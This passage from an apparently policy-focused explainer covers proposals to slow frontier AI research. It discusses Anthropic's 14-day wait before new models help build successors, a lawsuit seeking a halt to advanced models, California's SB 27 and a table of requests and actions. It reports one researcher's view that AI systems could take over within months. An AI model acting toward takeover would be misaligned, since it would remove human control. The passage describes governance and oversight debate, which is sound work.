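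Other critics think the companies have done far too little. Häggström had compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei advising the driver to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

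Lifland supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

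Amodei replied that the wait is a first step that Anthropic might lengthen, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lifland agrees that practising a pause has some value. The familiar argument against one company stopping alone is a better argument for a law than for a 14-day wait, and there is no law yet.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

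The suit turns the old complaint about hypocrisy into a legal argument. The non-profits can ask why a court should let executives continue if they believe their products might kill everyone. The companies can reply that they are speaking openly about the risk rather than deceiving the public, and that they are asking for regulation. If the plaintiffs won, executives would have good reason to stop giving warnings, because those warnings could become evidence against them.

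### A binding proposal in California

On 8 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold.

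From 1 April 2027, those developers could use only a limited share of their computing power for frontier AI research. They would also have to wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could sell it to customers or use it for safety and security in the meantime. The proposal would make Amodei's waiting period compulsory and add the kind of cap that the AI Futures Project prefers. The veto of SB 1047 is a reason for caution about whether the proposal will become law.

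Professional forecasters on a panel organised by the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or compulsory, would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by a year or more, according to Oscar in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

### Requests and the nearest actions

| Request | Who made it | Nearest action | Binding or voluntary | Date due |
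|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators | Leaders who signed the Call for Control, September | Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | The same leaders | Paris declaration; planned US-China hotline | Voluntary in Paris; a diplomatic arrangement with China | None |
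| An international institution for AI | The same leaders | Britain's plan to take standards to the G20 | Voluntary | 2027 |
| Publication of the US framework for reviewing models | Advocacy groups, September | None; officials were still refusing in November | Neither | None |
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Amodei, September | Evaluators from METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Already working |
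| A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build others | Amodei, November | Anthropic's 14-day wait; SB 27 | Voluntary; SB 27 would bind | 1 April 2027, if SB 27 passes |
| Agreed limits on capability | Altman and Brockman, November | Anthropic's publication of its perplexity figures | Voluntary | None |
| More active use of the EU's powers | Brando Benifei, August | Reported plan to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI | Binding, with fines | As soon as December 2026 |
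| A halt to developing the most advanced models | Public Citizen and other non-profits, November | Lawsuit in San Francisco | Binding if a court orders it | None |
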